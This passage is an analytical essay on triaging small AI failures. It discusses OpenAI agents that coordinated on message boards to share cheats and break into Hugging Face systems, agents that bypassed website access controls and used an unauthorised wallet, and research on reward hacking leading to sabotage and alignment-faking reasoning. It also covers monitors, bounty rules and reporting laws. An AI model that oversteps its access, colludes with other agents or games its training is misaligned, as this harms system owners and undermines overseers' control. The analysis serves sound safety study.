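Artifactory's design alone does not easily explain the wiki posts, because the agents that wrote them used another channel on the open internet. But they also needed a gap in their restrictions, so the communication seems to have required both agents that looked for a way to communicate and an environment that offered one. Instructions also mattered. In a test after the incident, OpenAI found that the system prompt and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT could make agents over a hundred times less likely to attack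 the infrastructure during ExploitGym.

Impossible tasks connect May and July more clearly than the notes do. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the July board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a previously solved one. The agents of 8 and 12 May also had tasks they could not complete. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, but a developer can check tasks for ordinary bugs, such as missing files or dead links, without reading any agent's reasoning.

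The longer OpenAI let an agent work on a task, the more likely the agent was to find and use the board.

### What hindsight adds

OpenAI's two documents differ slightly on its responsibility. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the shorter statement, it wrote "should" instead of "could". Neither document specifies which signals or what the response would have been.

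The signals varied in strength. By 5 July, responders had found an unauthorised administrator account and software that let agents run commands on Artifactory. That was already an exploit, so it is weak evidence about whether small failures predict large ones. On 27 June, they had only an alert about network scanning and the knowledge that agents were using an improvised message board. Pausing one evaluation to check would have caused little disruption, so it would have been worth doing even if most such alerts reveal no serious problem.

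The case is much weaker for the stray file and the first notes. OpenAI has reviewed millions of records of its agents' work, but it has not published how many agents left files where they should not have, or how many of those files led to nothing. It acknowledges that broken tasks are hard to avoid in large training runs, so a great many agents may have had tasks they could not complete. If a thousand stray files appear for every break-in, an investigator who opened one at random in May would have had a 0.1% chance of picking the one that led to a break-in.

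The wiki is a partial example of a similar anomaly with a milder outcome. Agents there shared cheats and ways around their restrictions for weeks, and some tried to tamper with the site, but there is no public evidence that this led to a breach like the one at Hugging Face. Two boards are too few to establish a base rate, and the researchers found both the wiki and the further sites by searching for problems.

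OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which uses AI to read the agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, since many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate, and for its review it improved the monitors using what it had learned from this incident. A fairer test would run the monitors on evaluations whose outcomes their designers did not know.

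### Does small cheating lead to worse?

OpenAI's record cannot show whether rewarded cheating in training caused the later attack, because nobody trained the same model without rewarding cheating. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied this question experimentally in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training programme that they knew allowed those cheats. The cheats were small, such as making a test program stop early and report success.

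When the model learned to cheat, it also began to do worse on every test of wider misconduct, although the researchers had not trained it to misbehave in those ways. When they asked it to help write a program to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, and its detectors were only 65% as effective as a normal model's. When they asked about its goals, half of its answers included reasoning about how to appear well-behaved while having other aims. Standard safety training then made it behave well in ordinary chats, but some of the misconduct continued when it worked as an agent.

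The team also repeated the training after adding a line to the instructions that described cheating as acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated over 99% of the time, but its misconduct on the other tests fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers think that a model that cheats against its instructions learns to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and that permission to cheat breaks the association.

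This experiment is better evidence of a common cause than any history of an incident can be, because the researchers controlled what the model learned. It also shows that a count of small failures can mislead, since two models cheated almost all the time but one was far more dangerous than the other. The main limitation is that the researchers supplied the cheats and chose tasks where they would work, so the 12% does not estimate the rate for models that pick up cheating by themselves.

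Misconduct can also spread from one agent to another. OpenAI describes an agent that paused during the July attack because it recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. Some agents refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

Cheating can spread without getting worse, as when a thousand agents copy the same shortcut. But on a shared board, each new agent also adds attempts at whatever the group is trying to do, and one success is enough to give the rest a way in. The number of other agents that can see a lapse therefore matters when judging it, even if it is as minor as the note of 12 May.

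## How developers and regulators sort small failures

As far as is known, nobody at OpenAI saw the note of 12 May, so nobody there had to decide what it meant. When a developer learns of a small failure, someone has to choose whether to investigate it, pass it on or close the report. The large AI companies publish some of their rules for making that choice, and governments have begun to set their own.

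A user who sees something odd can press a feedback button. A researcher is more likely to report it to a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic, for example, promises in its May 2026 bounty policy to acknowledge a report within three business days. Staff at a bounty programme first check whether it covers this kind of flaw, then try to reproduce the flaw, look for earlier reports of it and judge how much harm it could do. Most minor model failures drop out at the first check because the programme doesn't cover them.

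### What the bounty programmes exclude

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all pay for reports of some AI flaws, but exclude most complaints about what a model says from their public programmes. OpenAI (2026) started a Safety Bug Bounty in March for dangerous misuse that doesn't meet the definition of a security vulnerability. Even this programme excludes jailbreaks, such as those that only make the model swear or repeat what anyone could find with a search engine.

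| Company | Outside the public bounty | Where those reports go | What makes a report count |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Jailbreaks, and content-policy bypasses with no demonstrated harm | Private programmes for some kinds of harm | An outsider hijacks an agent to leak data or do harm, in at least half of attempts |
| Google | Jailbreaks, alignment problems and prompt injection as such | The feedback function inside each product | Changes to a victim's account or data, or leaks of sensitive data |
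| Microsoft | Harmful or false content, leaked system prompts, and injections that affect only the attacker | For content, the security portal, under "AI derived harm" | Access to another user's data or account, above all when the victim need not click |
| Anthropic | Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations | A separate email address | A working demonstration of a flaw in its code or infrastructure |

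Microsoft publishes the most detailed severity scale of the four. It rates a prompt injection Critical if the attacker can take another user's data or act on that user's behalf without the user doing anything, and Important if the user has to click. EchoLeak would be Critical on this scale, and the earlier Copilot flaw that hid email in a link would be Important.

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* typically pays nothing for a prompt injection that has no security effect on anyone but the attacker. A researcher who found that the trick behind the 2022 joke replies on Twitter worked on Copilot today could therefore demonstrate the weakness that EchoLeak exploited and get no reward, unless they also found a way to reach someone else's data.

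Microsoft rates leaks of training data by how sensitive the data is. Reconstructing a training record is rated Important if the record was confidential and Low if it was public, and Microsoft pays nothing for Low-rated reports under the Copilot rules. The text that the repeated-word attack extracted from ChatGPT matched public web pages, so a similar leak from Copilot might be rated Low. That rating would reasonably reflect the harm done by those records, but not the seriousness of the weakness that released them.

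These boundaries also change. Microsoft paid nothing for moderate-severity Copilot flaws until February 2025, when, according to eWeek, it began offering up to $5,000 for them on the grounds that even moderate flaws can matter.

Developers pay for jailbreaks when the danger is serious enough. OpenAI runs a private programme for universal jailbreaks in biology, and has raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000. A universal jailbreak is one method that defeats the safeguards on a whole set of dangerous questions. OpenAI may also pay smaller sums for partial successes. This is sensible because the attackers who beat Data Sentinel built their exploit from partial successes. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes a similar invitation-only programme.

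### The reasons for excluding them

Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we're securing the AI frontier* why Google handles bad answers outside its bug bounty. To diagnose a bad answer, its safety staff need details such as the model version and the user's context, which the feedback function collects automatically and a bounty report may lack. Bad answers also need a different remedy, usually long-term training of the whole model. Google wants its bounty to bring in security and abuse reports quickly, and told researchers that such a programme isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues", as SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports.

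Similarly, OpenAI will consider flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific, practical fix. It considers only technical flaws for public CVE numbers and sends jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses to other channels.

These are good administrative reasons. A security engineer can't patch a tendency to flatter, and paying for every rude answer would bring in more reports than the team could handle. But the companies are sorting failures partly by who can repair them and how, which doesn't show whether a failure shares a cause with something worse. The sorting may also separate related evidence. If one team receives odd outputs through a feedback button and another receives reports of data leaks through a bounty, someone has to compare the two before anyone can notice a common cause. OpenAI at least lets its safety and security bounty teams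 pass reports to each other.

The requirement to reproduce a flaw is harder to defend for models than for ordinary software. OpenAI asks that a hijack of an agent work at least 50% of the time. A hidden instruction that works 5% of the time would fail that test, but an attacker who sent it to 1,000 people whose agents read it would hijack about 50 of them. A threshold does spare staff from investigating accidents that never recur, and 50% is easy to check with a few tries. It would be fairer to ask researchers how many times they tried and how many attempts succeeded, then weigh the success rate against how many people an attacker could reach.

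Companies also stop counting weaknesses they already know about. Anthropic is working on a general fix for bypasses of the permission prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent, and warns that it will probably close new reports of them as duplicates. It also pays only one reward for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. Both rules save money and effort. They don't make prediction worse as long as someone records the duplicates, because finding many routes to one weakness suggests that blocking them one by one won't be enough.

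### The case for reporting more

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers accept reports of a much wider class of flaws, including safety problems and other unwanted effects that security teams would not call vulnerabilities. The finder would fill in a standard form identifying the system, explaining how to reproduce the flaw, and estimating how severe and how common it is. Researchers who follow agreed rules would get legal protection, because some now stay silent for fear of losing their accounts or being sued. A coordinating body would pass each report to every developer whose system might have the same flaw.

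Good evidence supports the last proposal. The jailbreaks that GPTFuzzer developed often worked on other companies' chatbots too, so a report that reaches only one company leaves the others exposed. The form would also help with the 5% hijack, because a triager could see at once that the flaw is rare but real. But a wider definition brings in more reports, most of them about harmless flaws, and developers would still have to decide which ones to read closely.

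Rehberger, who found the Copilot link flaw, worries that companies come to accept small failures when no disaster follows. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025) takes its title phrase from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who used it to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Each safe return had made the damage to the O-rings seem more acceptable. Rehberger argues that AI companies are doing the same with agents. In his view, they know that a model's output is unreliable and that attackers can influence it, but they give agents more access because they mistake the lack of a successful attack for good security.

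This is an argument by analogy, and like all disaster stories it leaves out the many deviations that organisations get used to and that are harmless. But it does identify the error of treating a safe outcome as evidence about the danger when the failure had no fair chance to cause harm. An agent that ignores an instruction a thousand times in a sealed sandbox provides very little evidence about what it would do with access to a bank account. The same error may have contributed to OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let an evaluation continue.

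### A hunch about GPT-4o

One triage decision is unusually well documented because OpenAI published an account of it within days. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the updated model flattered them and agreed with almost anything. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

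*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes what the company knew before it released a new version of its model. Automated evaluations looked good, and people seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style. Nobody had yet flagged sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and none of the evaluations OpenAI used for release decisions measured it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' vague doubts and released the model.

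The favourable numbers were less independent than they seemed, though that choice looks defensible on a simple count of the evidence. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. People often enjoy agreement, so in a short test of whether they liked the model, they were likely to approve of the behaviour that training had strengthened. The testers were the only people in the process whose judgement didn't depend on users' approval.

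Delaying the update for a few more days of testing would also have done little harm, since OpenAI itself expected the change to be subtle. Releasing it exposed hundreds of millions of people to the change, so even a fairly small chance that the testers were right would have justified a delay.

The case is weaker evidence that testers' hunches predict trouble. OpenAI hasn't published how often testers felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine, and Bagian's point about last-minute doubts applies here too. The harm also wasn't an exploit, because users came across the behaviour in ordinary conversation, without anyone attacking the model or getting past a safeguard. A report of it would have counted as a content issue under any of the four public bounties.

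OpenAI later said that it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release, and that testers' impressions could block one even when the A/B results looked good. This policy catches more real problems but also causes some needless delays. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how often testers object, and a company could find out within a few years by logging every objection and its outcome.

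### What the law makes companies report

Companies decide which failures to investigate under their own rules. The law generally requires them to report an AI model's failure to a government only when it involves serious harm.

In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for these reports. California's SB 53 has covered large developers of frontier models since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will cover them from January 2027.

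| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline | Do near misses count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Deaths; serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | Generally not, though a breach can qualify before anyone is hurt |
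| California SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to escape controls | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Only the deception, and only if it materially raises catastrophic risk |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California after amendment | 72 hours | As in California |

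Nolan gives the European deadlines as two and 15 days, which are the shortest and longest in the code.

Of these laws, California's rule on deception comes closest to a duty to report precursors. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is harmed. But it excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, and the deception must point to a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An agent that lies about a failed test in order to finish its task would rarely meet these conditions.

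New York's legislature originally passed a broader definition that was closer to near-miss reporting. It would have covered a model acting without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, if either showed an increased risk of grave harm. Later amendments made the act similar to California's, but with a shorter deadline.

None of these rules would have required a report about the stray file of 8 May or the notes that followed it. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that even the activity on the German wiki fell outside the American laws. The European Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when.

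In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework that connects its safety practices to the Californian and European rules. This framework, too, concentrates on released models, although OpenAI in some cases applies its risk assessments to internal models that might circumvent oversight. Many of OpenAI's misbehaving agents were still in training or evaluation.

A legal threshold at serious harm limits how many reports regulators must handle, but it also means that they mainly learn of failures after serious harm has occurred. Lowering it would require a workable definition of a near miss, which is difficult. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that separates AI incidents, where harm has occurred, from hazards, where it plausibly could. One entry, *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI*, collects news articles about a single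 OpenAI announcement in December 2025. The monitor automatically labels most of these articles as hazards, several as incidents and a few as complementary information. A count of near misses based on such labels would depend heavily on how journalists had worded the story.

### OpenAI's list of misbehaviour

After the wiki became public in September 2026, OpenAI explained why it had kept quiet about it. In a statement reprinted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had long treated misalignment as a research question to discuss in publications such as its models' safety reports. It treated the wiki as misalignment, but it handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and announced it the next day. OpenAI thus handled similar behaviour differently depending on whether it involved breaking into somebody's systems.

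Later that month OpenAI adopted a procedure for publishing such cases, which *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes. Any employee can flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI aims to publish ready cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, usually those involving other organisations, take longer. Employees who think a case should be published can appeal to senior leadership if their colleagues overrule them.

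OpenAI favours publishing an incident even when it isn't sure the incident matters, and says it wants to develop more objective criteria for publication with other companies and regulators. The first six cases show how minor an entry can be. In one, a model uploaded a task image to a public file-hosting service without asking the user, so that it could run an image search. In another, an unreleased model added instructions to ignore its developers to summaries of its own work, and OpenAI found 27 such summaries.

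*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the list had grown to 19 cases by 16 October. The four newest dated from June, and OpenAI marked two of them critical. In one of these, an agent bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data, after questioning several times whether this was ethical. An automated grader marked some of its answers correct, so training may have rewarded the break-in. In one of the less serious cases, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet its testers had not given it.

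OpenAI did not learn of three of those four cases until August or September. A reporting deadline that starts when the company discovers the problem, whether it is 15 days or 72 hours, does not shorten the two or three months in which nobody noticed.

The people affected by a failure can wait even longer to hear about it. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government heard nothing until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". Both judgments can be true, since a portal's operators need to know that an agent got in even if it did little there. Only they can check what else the same opening exposes.

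The published list is a clear improvement on publishing nothing, and it includes several failures that no law or bounty would have brought to light. But it can't be used to estimate a base rate, because OpenAI doesn't say how many smaller failures it found and left out. Most of the cases come from May and June, which may reflect how the models behaved then or how thoroughly the company searched that period after the attack on Hugging Face.

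### How nuclear engineers score a near miss

The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, has addressed the same problem through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme since 1979. For each significant event at a reactor, analysts estimate the probability that it would have led to core damage, the overheating and partial destruction of the nuclear fuel. The estimate doesn't depend on how much harm the event did.

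They start from a model of the plant that lists the ways an accident could unfold and the equipment that would have to fail along each path. Then they set whatever actually broke to "failed" and calculate the chance that everything else standing in the way would have failed too. In an invented example, a storm cuts off a plant's outside power while one of its two backup generators is out of order. Records from similar equipment suggest that the second generator fails one time in 50, that engineers would fail to restore power in time one time in 10, and that the last emergency pump fails one time in 20. The score is:

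1/50 × 1/10 × 1/20 = 1/10,000

Analysts use a slightly different calculation for a faulty part that was never needed while it was broken. They multiply the resulting increase in the yearly chance of core damage by the fraction of the year that the fault lasted. If the fault raised the chance from one in 100,000 a year to one in 10,000 and lasted 36 days, about a tenth of a year, the score is about nine in a million.

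The NRC calls an event a precursor if it scores at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it scores at least one in a thousand. Both invented events would count as precursors, although neither damaged anything.

A real event in 2002, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, scored far higher. Workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the pressurised water. The lining held and the fuel was unharmed, but the NRC put the added chance of core damage at about six in a thousand, after allowing for other faults in the plant's safety systems at the time. There had been smaller signs for years. Boric acid deposits had built up on the lid, and staff had kept replacing filters in the reactor building that were clogged with rust particles.

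The rust in those filters was an anomaly in the strictest sense, because it was harmless in itself but had a dangerous cause. The scoring method would not have detected it, since a precursor analysis begins only after someone has understood what is broken. The method is good at stopping people from dismissing a serious event because it happened to cause no harm. By contrast, a bounty programme that pays only for demonstrated effects gives such an event a low rating.

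AI developers have no comparable diagram of a language model, and they lack much else this calculation needs. Core damage is one well-defined outcome, while an AI system can fail in many very different ways. Reactor parts also stay much the same for years, so failure records can build up, but developers replace their models every few months.

Developers could draw such a diagram for the software around a model. Suppose an email assistant follows a hidden instruction 5% of the time, a filter misses 20% of such emails, and a way to send data out is open 10% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives a one in 1,000 chance that a given malicious email causes a leak. But an attacker, unlike a storm that hits a plant, can study the system first. An attacker who has learned to beat the filter and waits until the way out is open succeeds 5% of the time, which is 50 times as often. The safeguards'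 failures may also not be independent, just as the actions of the agents at Hugging Face were not.

A rough version, without exact probabilities, could still be useful. For each anomaly, a triager can list which safeguards failed, which held and which nobody tested. This would have separated the stray file of 8 May from the goblins, which did not get past any safeguard.

### What it costs to look

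The case for investigating every failure is weakest on the workload it would create for reviewers. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that submissions to Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes for OpenAI and others, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March 2026, and that most were false alarms or poor reports written by AI. The curl project, which maintains a data-transfer tool, had already suspended its paid bounty in January. SecurityWeek reports that the Internet Bug Bounty, which covers widely shared software, also stopped taking new reports. Anthropic now reserves the right to close AI-written reports that describe only a theoretical problem.

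An anomaly is worth investigating if the investigation costs less than the probability of a real flaw multiplied by the harm that finding it would prevent. In the invented example of 10,000 anomalies, about one in seven flagged anomalies reflected an exploitable flaw, compared with one in 470 of the rest. Suppose each investigation costs $2,000 and always finds the flaw if there is one.

| Harm prevented per flaw | Expected benefit, flagged anomaly | Expected benefit, unflagged anomaly |
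|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | about $70,000 | about $1,100 |
| $10 million | about $1.4 million | about $21,000 |

If each flaw would cause $500,000 in harm, the developer should investigate only the flagged anomalies. At $10 million, even the unflagged ones are worth the money. But a team that handles five a day would need more than seven years to get through all 9,425 of them, so in practice the limit is skilled staff time. The developer also has to guess the probability and the harm, and people who have seen a thousand harmless anomalies will tend to guess low.

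Some checks take so little effort that developers can apply them to nearly every small failure. They can rerun a strange prompt a hundred times automatically, find out whether an outsider can trigger the behaviour at will, and look up what data and tools the affected product can reach. Temporary precautions often take even less effort. For example, OpenAI's monitoring of agents for its customers can stop a conversation before anyone has established what went wrong. *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's guide for developers, explains that a flag means only that someone should review the agent's actions. A false alarm therefore interrupts the user, which is very annoying if the agent was about to rename a file but tolerable if it was about to delete a database.

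The joke replies suggest another easy habit, which is to record why each report was closed. A sound decision to close a report can become wrong when the product changes. If the recorded reason is "no access to private data", for example, the developer can search for those words as soon as the product gains that access and reopen the reports.
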